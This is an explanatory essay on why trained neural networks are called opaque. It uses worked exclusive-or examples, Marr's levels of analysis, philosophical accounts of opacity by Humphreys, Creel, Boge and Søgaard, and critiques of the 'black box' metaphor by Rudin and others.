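# The opacity of trained neural networks and the rival interpretations it allows

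## What a trained neural network is and what it means to interpret one

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many small, similar parts. Its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, which a training procedure adjusts until the function does some task well. Some networks recognise faces or transcribe speech, and the large language models in chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are also neural networks. Anyone with a copy of a network can read every number in it and rerun every step of its arithmetic. But nobody, including the people who built it, can say exactly how a large network's arithmetic solves its task.

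Trained neural networks are usually called opaque because even an expert with full access to one cannot say why it gives the outputs it does, or how training produced it. The more popular term is "black box", and philosophers distinguish several kinds of opacity. To interpret a network is to explain what opacity leaves unexplained. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to do this by studying the network's internals. They look for features, which are properties of the input that a network seems to track, and for circuits, which are parts of a network that carry out some identifiable computation. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the belief behind this work, that a mechanistic description people can understand exists and that careful study can uncover it. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), existing methods explain only parts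 of what goes on, and only for processes simpler than the high-level abilities that people most want explained.

### Units, layers and weights

The building block is the unit, or neuron. It multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, give a unit with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. For the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the sum is 0.87. The function may squash the sum into the range from 0 to 1, which turns 0.87 into 0.70. A simpler function, perhaps the most common choice, is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps a positive sum as it is and replaces a negative one with 0. In symbols, it is max(0, z), where z is the sum. The function's output is the unit's activation.

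Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. A "hidden" layer is simply one between the input and the output. After training, the weights (a term that usually includes the biases) are fixed, and the network computes new activations for each input.

A small task called "exclusive or" shows why hidden layers matter. Given two inputs that are each on (1) or off (0), the output should be 1 when exactly one input is on. Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit that outputs 1 whenever its sum is above zero cannot do this task. If the unit has weights w1 and w2 and bias b, its sum with both inputs off is b, so b must be zero or less. With one input on, the sum is w1 + b or w2 + b, and both must be above zero. Adding these two sums shows that w1 + w2 + 2b is above zero, so w1 + w2 + b is greater than −b, which is at least zero. But w1 + w2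 + b is the sum with both inputs on, so the unit wrongly outputs 1 in that case too.

Two hidden units are enough to get round this. The following network is one that Jurafsky and Martin take from an earlier textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues (2016):

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

(Jurafsky and Martin apply one more ReLU to y, which changes none of the outputs below.) The network has only four possible inputs, so one can work through them all.

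| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is 1 exactly when one input is on.

### Training

Someone chose those weights by hand, but in practice a training procedure finds them, starting from small random numbers and a set of examples labelled with the right answers. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers, for instance by squaring the difference. The procedure, called gradient descent, then calculates for each weight how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For networks with several layers, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates these changes by applying the chain rule of calculus layer by layer, from the output backwards.

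Suppose the small network from the earlier example is correct except for the weight on h2, which is −1 instead of −2. The first three rows of the table still come out right, because h2 is 0 there. The last row gives 2 − 1 = 1 instead of 0, so the squared loss is 1. If v is the faulty weight, the loss in that row is (2 + v)² and its derivative is 2(2 + v), which equals 2 at v = −1. With a step size of 0.1, the weight moves from −1 to −1.2, and the loss falls to 0.64. The next step takes the weight to −1.36 and the loss to about 0.41. Further steps bring the weight ever closer to −2.

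Real training repeatedly adjusts all the weights together. The loss depends only on the outputs, so nothing in the procedure specifies how the network should compute them.

A language model is a network trained in this way on text. It takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use the example "So long and thanks for", after which a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To produce text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. The standard design is the transformer, which turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of 12 to 96 or more blocks (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). In each block, an attention layer adds to a token's list a weighted mixture of information from that token and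 earlier ones, and then a feedforward layer adds its own contribution. The feedforward layer has the same form as the network in the table, but in the original 2017 transformer it had 2,048 hidden units instead of two. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, and the largest models now have trillions.

### Two descriptions of the same numbers

A network's output can always be explained by writing out the arithmetic that produced it. For the bottom row of the table, that means 1 + 1 = 2, then 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, then 2 − 2·1 = 0. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls this the "straightforward explanation" and points out that it amounts to a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input. It is also typically a poor explanation, because it is neither short nor illuminating. This is tolerable with two hidden units, but for a model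 with 405 billion weights, the reader would understand little more than before. People want a shorter explanation, in terms that are meaningful to them.

For the small network there are at least two candidates.

In the first description, h1 counts the inputs that are on, and h2 measures how far the count exceeds one. When there is an excess, the output subtracts twice that amount from the count, which brings the total back to zero.

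The second is about logic, where h1 means "at least one input is on", h2 means "both inputs are on", and the output means "h1 but not h2".

Both descriptions give the right output in all four rows, but they interpret the activations differently. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), which concerns small networks trained on logical tasks of this kind, an explanation needs a "what" and a "where". The "what" is the algorithm, and the "where" is the part of the network that carries it out, together with a mapping from activations to the algorithm's variables. In the counting description, an activation of 2 in h1 stands for the number 2, while in the logical one, every activation of h1 above zero stands for "true".

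The counting description fits better than the logical one, though. When both inputs are on, h1 is 2, as a count should be. The logical description, "at least one input is on", gives no reason to expect a larger number with two inputs on than with one. The weight of −2 also supports the counting description. If h1 and h2 were both plain truth values, 0 or 1, the obvious rule for the output would be h1 − h2, and a weight of −2 would make the bottom row −1. The weight has to be −2 to cancel the h1 value of 2 in that row.

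One can also change an activation and observe the effect. In the second row, where one input is on, forcing h1 from 1 to 2 changes the output from 1 to 2. The counting description predicts this. The logical description predicts no change, because h1 is "true" at both values. A defender of the logical description can reply that any output above zero means "yes". This makes the description fit the result, but leaves the sizes of the numbers unexplained. The particular value 2 is arbitrary, since tripling the weights going into h1 and dividing the weight coming out of it by three keeps every output the same while changing h1's values to 0, 3, 3 and 6. Two inputs still give twice the activation of one. So people can agree about every number in a network and still have grounds for preferring one description of it to another.

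### Marr's three levels

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr proposed studying information-processing systems at three levels, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies them to language models. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps the system uses. The implementation level covers how something physical carries out those steps, which for networks usually means the units and weights. The small network's task is to report whether exactly one input is on. Counting and logic are rival accounts of its algorithm. Its implementation is two hidden units with the weights given above.

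*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) gives a comparable set of claims about a language model. The claim about the task is that the model can complete sentences grammatically. The claim about the algorithm is that the model first locates the subject, then works out whether it is singular or plural, and picks the matching verb. The claim about implementation is that a certain set of neurons encodes whether the subject is singular or plural.

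People disagree about networks mostly at the algorithmic level. They know the task, or at least the training objective, because people wrote it down, and they can read the weights. But no programmer wrote the algorithm or chose the representations, which, as Ku and colleagues note, emerge in training and need not sit in any one place in the network. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) argues that without some interpretation, one can describe the algorithmic level only trivially, by calling the network's lists of numbers its representations and its entire computation its algorithm. A tool that breaks activations up into features does not settle the interpretation by itself, because, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out, such a breakdown is not unique.

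The other two levels are also useful. Knowing only that a language model learned to predict likely text, McCoy and colleagues (2024) expected it to do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where that should make no difference. Ku and colleagues report the result for GPT-4, a model from 2023: it counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but 17% of the time when it was 29, a number that is presumably rarer in ordinary writing. This finding did not require looking inside the model.

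The borders between levels are also not sharp. Ku and colleagues concede that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. In the small network, for example, "h1 counts the inputs" describes both a method and a particular unit. Mixing up levels can also make disputes look deeper than they are. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) studies networks trained to add the way a clock does, starting again from zero after a fixed number. Earlier analyses had disagreed about how such networks work. The paper attributes much of the confusion to comparisons that did not keep the levels apart, and finds a common solution at a more abstract level than the circuits on which those analyses differed.

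### Three frameworks

In both the counting and logical descriptions, h1 stands for something, and the two differ only in what that is. Jurafsky and Martin likewise say the hidden layer forms a "representation of the input". A representation is an internal state that stands for something, but what else a state needs to count as one is disputed. Some disagreements about networks are about whether a good description should mention representations at all.

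A framework is a set of basic concepts for describing mechanisms, such as symbol, distributed state or habit. Applying a framework to a particular network gives a reading of that network. In *An Alternative to Cognitivism*, Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023) claim that opacity leaves networks open to diverse interpretations through different frameworks, since nobody can say exactly how networks solve their tasks. They propose a phenomenological reading as an alternative to the existing ones, not as the only valid approach. Opacity cannot be the only reason networks allow several readings, because the network in the table is fully visible and still allowed two descriptions. Anyone could check in a minute how well each description fitted that network, whereas in a large network it is hard even to find the right thing to check.

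Cognitivism is the view that cognition consists of applying rules to internal symbols that stand for things in the world. On a cognitivist reading, a trained network has learned symbol-like representations of properties of its input, and its later layers compute with them.

According to connectionism, cognition arises from many simple connected units whose joint activity need not decompose into symbols. On a connectionist reading, the overall pattern of activations produces the network's behavior, whether or not any single unit represents anything.

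Phenomenology is the philosophical study of how things appear in first-person experience. A phenomenological reading likens a trained network to a habit or skill. On this reading, past examples shape the network's weights much as practice shapes how a person sees and acts, without the network storing each example separately.

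## Philosophical arguments about what makes a network opaque

Beckmann and colleagues claim that opacity leaves a network open to several interpretations. Philosophers disagree about what opacity is and which properties of a network cause it. Many of them start from a definition that Paul Humphreys wrote with computer simulations in mind.

### Opaque to whom

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not know every epistemically relevant element of the process at that time. The process is *essentially* opaque to the agent if the agent's nature makes it impossible to ever know them all.

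In this sense, a process can be opaque to one person and not to another. What counts as relevant also varies between people. Humphreys points out that one mathematician may need a step to accept a proof, while another finds the step too trivial to keep. A process can also stop being opaque to someone as they learn more about it. The exclusive-or network in the previous section was probably opaque to most readers until they worked through its table.

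Essential opacity is relative, since it depends on the nature of the agent trying to understand the process. Humphreys thinks most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans, because the computations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), replies that speed doesn't make a computation opaque. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer happens too fast to follow, but a person can go through it afterwards.

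The harder question for networks is which elements are relevant. If they are the weights, then a model with 405 billion of them is opaque to every human being but would be transparent to a person with unlimited memory. That seems wrong, because such a person could recite every weight and still have no idea how the model picks a plural verb. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a similar problem. A computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape, and it is unclear how anyone would find the water's temperature or turbulence in it.

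So the relevant elements probably include facts at a higher level than the arithmetic. Humphreys's later work also suggests this. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) reports that he came to describe deep networks (those with several hidden layers) as having "representational opacity". In 2017, Alvarado and Humphreys had already asked whether some opaque representations, whose features match no familiar concept in language, might be permanently unknowable.

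### Secrecy, code and learning

Some of what people call opacity has nothing to do with how networks work. Burrell (2016), as summarised in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), named three sources: corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the scale and complexity of the system. Publication and education can remove the first two, but neither does much about the third. Rudin (2019) gives the example of a tool that courts use to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend. It is closed to outsiders because a company owns it, though its documentation indicates that it is not too complicated to understand. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) similarly distinguishes "shallow opacity", which affects users and the people whose data a system handles, from the "black box" kind, which also affects experts.

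Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge that even skilled people with access to a system may lack. Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm the system carries out, structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realises that algorithm, and run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data. Someone can have one kind without another. Climate models, for example, accumulate local fixes that make the program work but have no theoretical motivation, so a modeller who can state the algorithm on which the model was supposed to rest may be wrong about what the model now does.

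Creel compares functional and run transparency to Marr's algorithmic and implementation levels. Creel notes that "the algorithm" is ambiguous for trained networks, because one algorithm does the learning and another results from it. The learning algorithm, gradient descent, takes a few lines to write down, but nobody can write down what a large language model has learned.

Boge (2022) centers on a related distinction between "h-opacity", which concerns *how* a deep network learns, and "w-opacity", which concerns *what* it has learned. Boge argued that w-opacity is unique to deep networks and does not reduce to h-opacity. Someone with a complete log of training could trace how each weight reached its value but might still not know which pattern in the world the weights correspond to.

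### Five suspects

In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2024) goes beyond these distinctions to examine which properties of a network make it opaque. Søgaard calls a network inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot explain, in general, why a given input leads to a given output. It is training-opaque if they cannot explain, in general, how its parameters (the numbers it learns, such as weights) came from its training data. A doctor can justify a cancer diagnosis in two corresponding ways, by pointing to a patch on the X-ray or by saying that past patients with the same symptoms had cancer.

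This looks much like Boge's distinction, but Søgaard thinks the two may not coincide. People commonly call other learning methods inference-opaque too, such as ensembles that stack many models. So if w-opacity is unique to deep networks, it must differ slightly from inference-opacity.

Søgaard tests five properties that other writers have blamed for opacity. The test is to take a model that everyone agrees is transparent, add one of the properties in the most natural way, and see whether the model becomes opaque. If it does, the property is sufficient for opacity. Removing a property from a network would not work as a test if opacity had several sources, just as shortening a book's sentences does not make it easy to read if its subject is also hard.

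One of the transparent models is a small decision tree, a set of nested if-else rules. Søgaard's example labels red cylinders and blue boxes "1", and red boxes and blue cylinders "0". This is exclusive-or again, because the answer is 1 when the object is red or a box, but not both. The other model is a small Naive Bayes classifier. It estimates from the training data how common each feature is in each class, then combines the estimates as if the features were independent.

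Søgaard reaches a verdict on all ten combinations of property and kind of opacity.

| Property | What it means | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | The model has an overwhelming number of parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuity | It computes with continuous values, not discrete symbols | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | Its outputs are not a weighted sum of its inputs | No | No |
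| Instrumentality | Its parameters have no defined meaning | No | No |
| Incrementality | It learns from small batches of data in a certain order | No | Yes, unless the order is guaranteed not to matter |

**Size.** Søgaard argues that a Naive Bayes classifier with a million parameters is opaque, though many machine learning researchers would deny this because one can look at each parameter separately. Suppose a classifier tells positive film reviews from negative ones. One can explain its verdict on a 50-word review by saying that four positive words outweigh two negative ones, or on a 100-word review that eight outweigh four. As reviews get longer, the relevant words eventually exceed what anyone can hold in short-term memory, and the explanation fails. Size doesn't make the classifier's training opaque, because each parameter reflects a frequency in the training data and can be calculated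 by hand however many there are.

Continuity alone does not seem to make a model opaque, since naive Bayes classifiers compute with continuous probabilities and small ones are transparent in both senses. If this is right, forcing a network's weights to take only two values would not make it transparent.

**Nonlinearity.** Small decision trees are nonlinear and easy to understand. Søgaard also gives a chain of two nonlinear steps:

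f(x) = 3x + 4 if x > 30, otherwise x

g(x) = 4·f(x) + 3 if f(x) > 15, otherwise x

With a little work, a reader can see that the result is x for x up to 15, 4x + 3 for x above 15 and up to 30, and 12x + 19 for x above 30. (Søgaard calls these steps ReLUs, although a real ReLU bends at its threshold and does not jump.) Most readers couldn't work out a much longer chain, but Søgaard attributes that to its size.

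**Instrumentality.** Some philosophers complain that hidden units have no inherent meaning, and Søgaard suspects this intuition motivates Boge's w-opacity. Søgaard answers that scientists combine variables all the time. Mass, for example, is volume times density, and a decision tree with a node for mass is no harder to follow than one without it.

This is the least convincing of the ten verdicts, because the property being tested was the lack of a defined meaning, and "mass" is a combination whose meaning everybody knows. A better example, which Søgaard also mentions, is a clustering method that sorts data into groups corresponding to nothing in particular. People usually consider such methods transparent. Similarly, nobody assigned a meaning to h1 in the exclusive-or network, yet anyone can explain each of the network's outputs, so it is not inference-opaque. But the counting and logical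 descriptions still differ on what h1 stands for, so a network can be not opaque under Søgaard's definition and still allow rival interpretations.

**Incrementality.** Suppose a second network's random starting weights happen to be the same as the weights a first network has after training. The two networks are equally easy or hard to understand, so training history cannot matter to inference-opacity. It does matter to training-opacity, even in a tiny model. Take a model with one weight v, which it outputs whatever the input, and let each training step move v halfway to the correct label. If v starts at 0 and the labels arrive in the order 1, 0, then v goes to 0.5 and ends at 0.25. In the order 0, 1, it stays at 0 and then ends at 0.5. Counting the labels would give a frequency of 0.5 either way. With millions of examples and no record of their order, nobody could reconstruct how v got its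 value. Søgaard allows an exception for methods like ID5R, which builds a decision tree incrementally but arrives at the same tree whatever order the examples come in.

Training can also be opaque for reasons other than incrementality. In a footnote, Søgaard says that k-means, a standard clustering method, is training-opaque because its result depends on randomly chosen starting points, which are not among the five suspects. This holds even for the ordinary version, which does not learn in batches.

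In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) give a larger role to sensitivity to the starting weights. They treat training as a dynamical system, like the weather or a ball on the peak of a roof, in which a tiny difference at the start may lead to a very different outcome. They also attribute opacity to feedback during training and sensitivity to the data.

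Stein and Raidl also disagree with Søgaard about how much access to the training history helps. Søgaard says that what led a network to its final function becomes accessible once we have that history. Stein and Raidl reply, in effect, that the designers of networks have full access to training and still do not understand much of what happens during it. One example is "grokking", in which a network suddenly starts to do well on new examples long after it has learned the training examples. The disagreement is partly about definitions. Søgaard wants to know how the data produced the parameters, while Stein and Raidl want to understand how the weights behave over time. A log of every update would, at least in principle, show how the data produced the parameters, but it might not explain grokking.

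### Properties in combination

Søgaard's test is good at convicting a property and much less good at clearing one. Suppose two properties cause opacity only when a model has both. Adding either to a model that lacks the other would leave it transparent, and both would pass. It is like testing a logical "and" by switching on one input at a time. Five properties, each present or absent, give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and starting from a model with none of them and adding one at a time covers only six. (Søgaard's starting models are not that bare, since small trees are already nonlinear and Naive Bayes is already continuous, so the test does cover a few more.)

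Søgaard anticipates the objection and gives two replies, the first being that other algorithms have the same properties as deep networks but no reputation for opacity. Some deep networks have no nonlinear activation functions and others use binary parameters, which leaves size, instrumentality and incrementality as the properties common to all of them. A table in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* lists five other algorithms that have all three, including online random forests, which are collections of decision trees that keep learning as data arrive. According to Søgaard, small online random forests are clearly inference-transparent, so instrumentality and incrementality together do not cause inference-opacity.

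That deals with one pair, but not with what happens in the hidden layers of a typical network, where continuous values, nonlinear functions and undefined meanings occur together.

The other reply is stronger. Søgaard has found no example in the literature of a small model that is inference-opaque, whatever its other properties, and offers the "bold empirical hypothesis" that there are none. One good counterexample would refute this hypothesis, and Søgaard admits to having no proof that size is the only source of inference-opacity.

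Even if the hypothesis is true, size could still contribute to opacity in combination with something else. A Naive Bayes classifier with 20 features adds up 20 contributions, and each feature's contribution is the same regardless of the other features' values. In a layer of 20 ReLU units, each unit either passes its sum on or outputs 0, which gives 2²⁰ conceivable patterns, slightly over a million. What one unit contributes to the final output can depend on which units are active in later layers. Both models get harder to understand as they grow, but there is no reason to expect the difficulty to increase at the same rate.

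The test cannot detect this difference because its only possible results are "opaque" and "transparent". Once a large Naive Bayes classifier counts as opaque, adding nonlinearity to it cannot change the result. Søgaard partly concedes this in another footnote, where he writes that depth adds complexity through interactions between parameters, and that some parameters play more complex roles than others. He still maintains that opacity results from size across such architectures. It seems safer to say that a model must be large to be opaque, as far as anyone knows, and that how large depends on the rest of its design.

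This matters for what one does about opacity. If size is the problem, the remedy is a smaller model that behaves like the original. Søgaard proposes choosing the approximation that minimises

(difference between its outputs and the original's) + λ × (number of nonzero parameters it has)

where λ sets how much one cares about brevity. A high λ gives a summary that is easy to grasp but less faithful. Current methods do not get close to a readable size. Søgaard mentions pruning techniques that can remove 19 out of 20 parameters with little loss of performance, which would still leave 50,000 out of a million. For a model with 405 billion weights, it would leave about 20 billion.

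A further difficulty with this proposal, which Søgaard does not discuss, is that the formula compares only outputs. The counting and logical descriptions of the exclusive-or network both match its outputs perfectly, so the formula could rank one above the other only for being shorter. It would not take into account the activations and weights that supported the counting description.

Weinberg's glass of water also casts doubt on the claim that size is sufficient for opacity. The glass contains far more molecules than any network has weights, but a physicist can explain a good deal about the water in terms of temperature and pressure. Søgaard could answer that this explanation is the sort of small, faithful summary he recommends, but then a large system is opaque only until someone finds such a summary. Beisbart (2026) lists the current lack of informative higher-level descriptions as a partial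 cause of the difficulties people have with machine learning models. Beisbart writes that "opacity" could refer to all these difficulties or only to a more specific problem that does much to explain them. *Clarifying the Opacity of Neural Networks* (Raleigh and Knoks 2025) also connects the philosophical debate with work on higher-level description, citing Marr and recent studies of circuits alongside Boge, Creel and Søgaard.

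### Whether opacity prevents understanding

Scientists use networks to study proteins, weather and disease, and many worry that an opaque model can predict such things without helping anyone understand them. Sullivan (2022) argues that the real obstacle to understanding is a lack of evidence connecting a model to what it represents, not opacity. One of Sullivan's examples is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of agents live on a checkerboard and move if too few of their neighbours are of their own kind. Even mild preferences produce segregated neighbourhoods. People can learn from this without knowing what language the program uses, or even whether there is a program, since they can run the model by hand with counters. But they do need evidence that people in real cities choose their homes in a similar way.

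Sullivan calls the lack of such evidence "link uncertainty", because it concerns the link between the model and the phenomenon. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* explains it as difficulty in establishing external validity, which requires that what holds in the model also holds outside it. Sullivan holds that high link uncertainty undermines understanding, but that a model can provide understanding without being simple or transparent. Suppose a network identifies malignant moles from photographs. If dermatologists have good independent evidence that a mole's appearance reflects the disease, the network's success may add to their understanding, even though nobody can explain how its weights produce its classifications.

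One can reply that comparing a trained network to Schelling's model is generous to the network. People who ignore the model's code still know its rules, because Schelling wrote them. In Creel's terms, the model is functionally transparent and only its structure or its run is hidden. With a trained network, the rules themselves are unknown. Creel also argues that mechanistic explanations require knowledge of a system's parts and the causal relations between them, so on some leading accounts of explanation, the inputs and outputs of a completely opaque system are not enough to explain it. Sullivan can accept this and say that the explanation comes mostly from the evidence about moles, but then the network contributes rather little. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* similarly observes that the understanding gained from machine learning is grounded in existing models that are not opaque.

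Opacity can also make link uncertainty worse. Søgaard imagines a doctor, Mary, whose patients with sleep apnoea all happened to have bushy eyebrows. She may now be diagnosing the condition partly by eyebrow, and a network trained on her records could learn to do the same. Plenty of evidence connects shallow breathing at night with sleep apnoea, but it would not support the network's diagnoses if the network were responding to eyebrows. A defender of Sullivan would suggest testing the network on patients with thin eyebrows, which doesn't require looking inside it. But somebody has to suspect the eyebrows before they can run that test. Creel argues for transparency partly because access to the process that produced a result makes it easier to detect problems nobody has thought of.

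I think Sullivan's argument survives these replies in a weaker form.

Understanding is possible despite opacity, but opacity limits how much of it can come from the network. Others have taken similar middle positions. Beisbart's *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025) examines the conditions under which deep networks give people explanatory understanding of the world. Crook and Kästner, writing about neuroscience, see no fundamental trade-off between how well a model predicts and how much understanding it can provide.

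All of this concerns using a network to understand the world. Understanding the network itself is a different goal, and Sullivan's argument does not show that one can reach it while the network remains opaque. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that safety, among other things, requires knowing how a trained system works as a whole, and that explaining it piece by piece does not provide this knowledge. A dermatologist might learn something about moles from a network that nobody understands, but an engineer who wants to know what the same network will do with an unfamiliar kind of photograph has to study the network. So does anyone choosing between a cognitivist and a connectionist reading of it, because evidence about moles cannot show whether the network contains a symbol for "irregular border" or only a pattern of activations with the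 same function.

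## The black box metaphor and its critics

The term "black box" originally referred to equipment that engineers could not open, or chose not to. People applied it to neural networks much later.

### From sealed equipment to readable weights

As early as 1921, electrical engineers described some circuits purely by the relation between input and output. The historian Peter Galison traces the popularity of the name "black box" to radar research during the Second World War, when a laboratory at MIT housed amplifiers, receivers and filters in black-speckled cases. Petrick writes in *Building the Black Box* that cyberneticians, who studied control and communication in machines and living things, adopted the concept from electronic engineers in the 1950s and 1960s. They later applied it to the human brain, among other things.

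The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby devoted a textbook chapter to the black box problem in 1956. An engineer receives a sealed box with terminals for input and output and has to deduce what he can about its contents. The problem sometimes arose in practice, as when a secret, sealed bomb-sight became defective and somebody had to decide without opening it whether to return it for repair or scrap it. The experimenter can only record inputs and outputs and look for regularities. Ashby concluded that everything one can learn about the box comes from rearranging this record.

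One of Ashby's exercises involves two boxes that look identical. Each has an adjustable input α and a dial showing a number x, which changes at every step to a new value x′:

Box I: x′ = x + 1 − α

Box II: x′ = (1 + α)x − 2 + α

The labels have fallen off, and the task is to find out which box is which. If α is 1 and both dials show 1, both will stay at 1 forever, so watching them is no use. But turning α to 0 makes Box I go up to 2 and Box II drop to −1.

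No such test can separate two boxes that respond identically to every input. Claude Shannon had shown that indefinitely many different circuits can produce any given behaviour. Bunge (1963), in *A General Black Box Theory*, proposed a general mathematical form for the relation between input and output, and called the theory "superficial" because it ignored the structure of the box. (Bunge's name for this was the "phenomenological approach", meaning one that sticks to outward behaviour. It is unrelated to the first-person phenomenology discussed elsewhere in these pages.)

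By 2016 journalists were calling neural networks black boxes. Castelvecchi's *Nature* article *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* begins with Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student who in 1991 was training a network to steer a Humvee by recording how he drove. When the vehicle approached a bridge, it swerved. Pomerleau had programmed the network himself and could read its weights, but he found the fault only by testing how it responded to many different images, much as Ashby's engineer would have done. The network had been using the grass at the roadside to find the direction of the road, so it steered wrongly at the bridge.

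This is the main change in the meaning of the term. Nobody had sealed Pomerleau's network, and he was certainly not ignoring what was inside it. Access to the weights does make a difference, though. Compare the exclusive-or network from the first section with this one:

g1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

g2 = max(0, x2 − x1)

y = g1 + g2

Both networks output 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. In this one, however, each hidden unit responds only when one particular input is on and the other is off, so neither unit counts anything. If someone sealed both networks in boxes with on/off switches, no experiment could tell them apart. An experimenter who could set the inputs halfway would see a difference, because with both at 0.5 the earlier network outputs 1 and this one outputs 0. Anyone who can read the weights also sees the difference immediately, but reading them does not settle every question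 of interpretation, since the earlier network's weights fit both a counting and a logical description.

### Access and understanding

One criticism of the metaphor is that it confuses a lack of access with a lack of understanding. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019), Rudin uses "black box" for a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. Deep networks tend to be too complicated, while COMPAS, the US courts' reoffending tool from the previous section, is proprietary. If people use the same term for both, they may call for publication where it would not help. For example, anyone can download the weights of Llama 3.1, but that does not make them easier to understand.

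A defender of the metaphor can reply that it has always covered more than objects with a closed casing. Ashby applied it to a child learning to work a door handle, and thought that all real objects are black boxes, even a bicycle, since nobody sees the forces between its atoms. In this broad sense, networks are black boxes, but so is everything else, so the term no longer describes anything peculiar to networks.

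The broad sense also obscures how much an expert can do with access. In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner distinguish two obstacles to understanding a network. Training produces a network without producing an explanation of it, and the explanation, if someone finds one, may not be simple. Research can supply an explanation, and sometimes it is simple. One of their examples is a 2021 study of InceptionV1, an image classifier. More than 50,000 of the network's parameters are involved in detecting curves, but Cammarata and colleagues found that these parameters carry out an algorithm that can be described in a few sentences. The researchers then rebuilt this part of the network from scratch. Ashby's engineer could also have built something that behaved like the contents of his box, but he could not have checked it against the original part by part.

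### Whether opacity is inevitable

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off, though calling networks black boxes can suggest that they do. When the data consist of meaningful features, such as a person's age and criminal record, she says, deep networks often do no better than much simpler models. DARPA, the US military's research agency, drew a smooth trade-off between the two in a chart that used no data and had no units on its axes. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, partly from records of cables dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Her team gained much more by interpreting the results, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from.

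Rudin's main example is COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, yet a list of three if-then rules based only on age and the number of past crimes is just as accurate. The extra factors also give people more chances to make mistakes. If each of 130 entries independently has a 1% chance of containing a typing error, about 73% of forms will contain at least one (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). Rudin doubts that the market will fix this, because a company can charge for COMPAS but has no obvious way to profit from three simple rules.

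Many researchers respond to opacity by building a second, simpler model to explain the first. Rudin objects that if the second model agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong about the original 10% of the time, and that if it always agreed, nobody would need the original. Even a model with nearly identical outputs may rely on different features. ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that race helped to predict its scores, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race at all, except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

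Rudin makes a strong case that courts needn't accept opaque risk scores, but a much weaker one that opacity is avoidable everywhere. Nobody has found a set of three rules that can do what a language model does. Castelvecchi reports that computer scientists see transparent methods as a complement to deep learning. Some of these methods may work well on problems that people have already described as abstract facts, but they are worse at perception, which requires extracting the facts from raw data. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, where interpretability is also much harder to define, though she thinks designers can build some forms of interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy.

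Her objection to explanations applies to a replacement model fitted to a network's outputs, but not to the description of the curve detectors, which came from the network's own weights. That description leaves out a great deal, but it can still be correct, just as a temperature reading can.

### The people around the model

Other critics think the metaphor draws attention to the wrong thing. In 2015 the legal scholar Frank Pasquale wrote about companies in finance and internet search that keep their methods secret, often with legal protection. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued in 2018 that seeing inside a system is not enough to hold anyone accountable for it, and that one should look across the system, at the people and institutions involved as well as the code. The same year, Taina Bucher argued that what algorithms do depends on shifting arrangements of people, data and software, so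 they are neither black nor boxes.

The COMPAS risk score does not take into account how serious the current crime is. Judges are told to combine the score with the seriousness of the crime themselves, but Rudin thinks many may not know that the score omits it. Even a perfect account of the model's arithmetic would not show what a particular judge did with the score.

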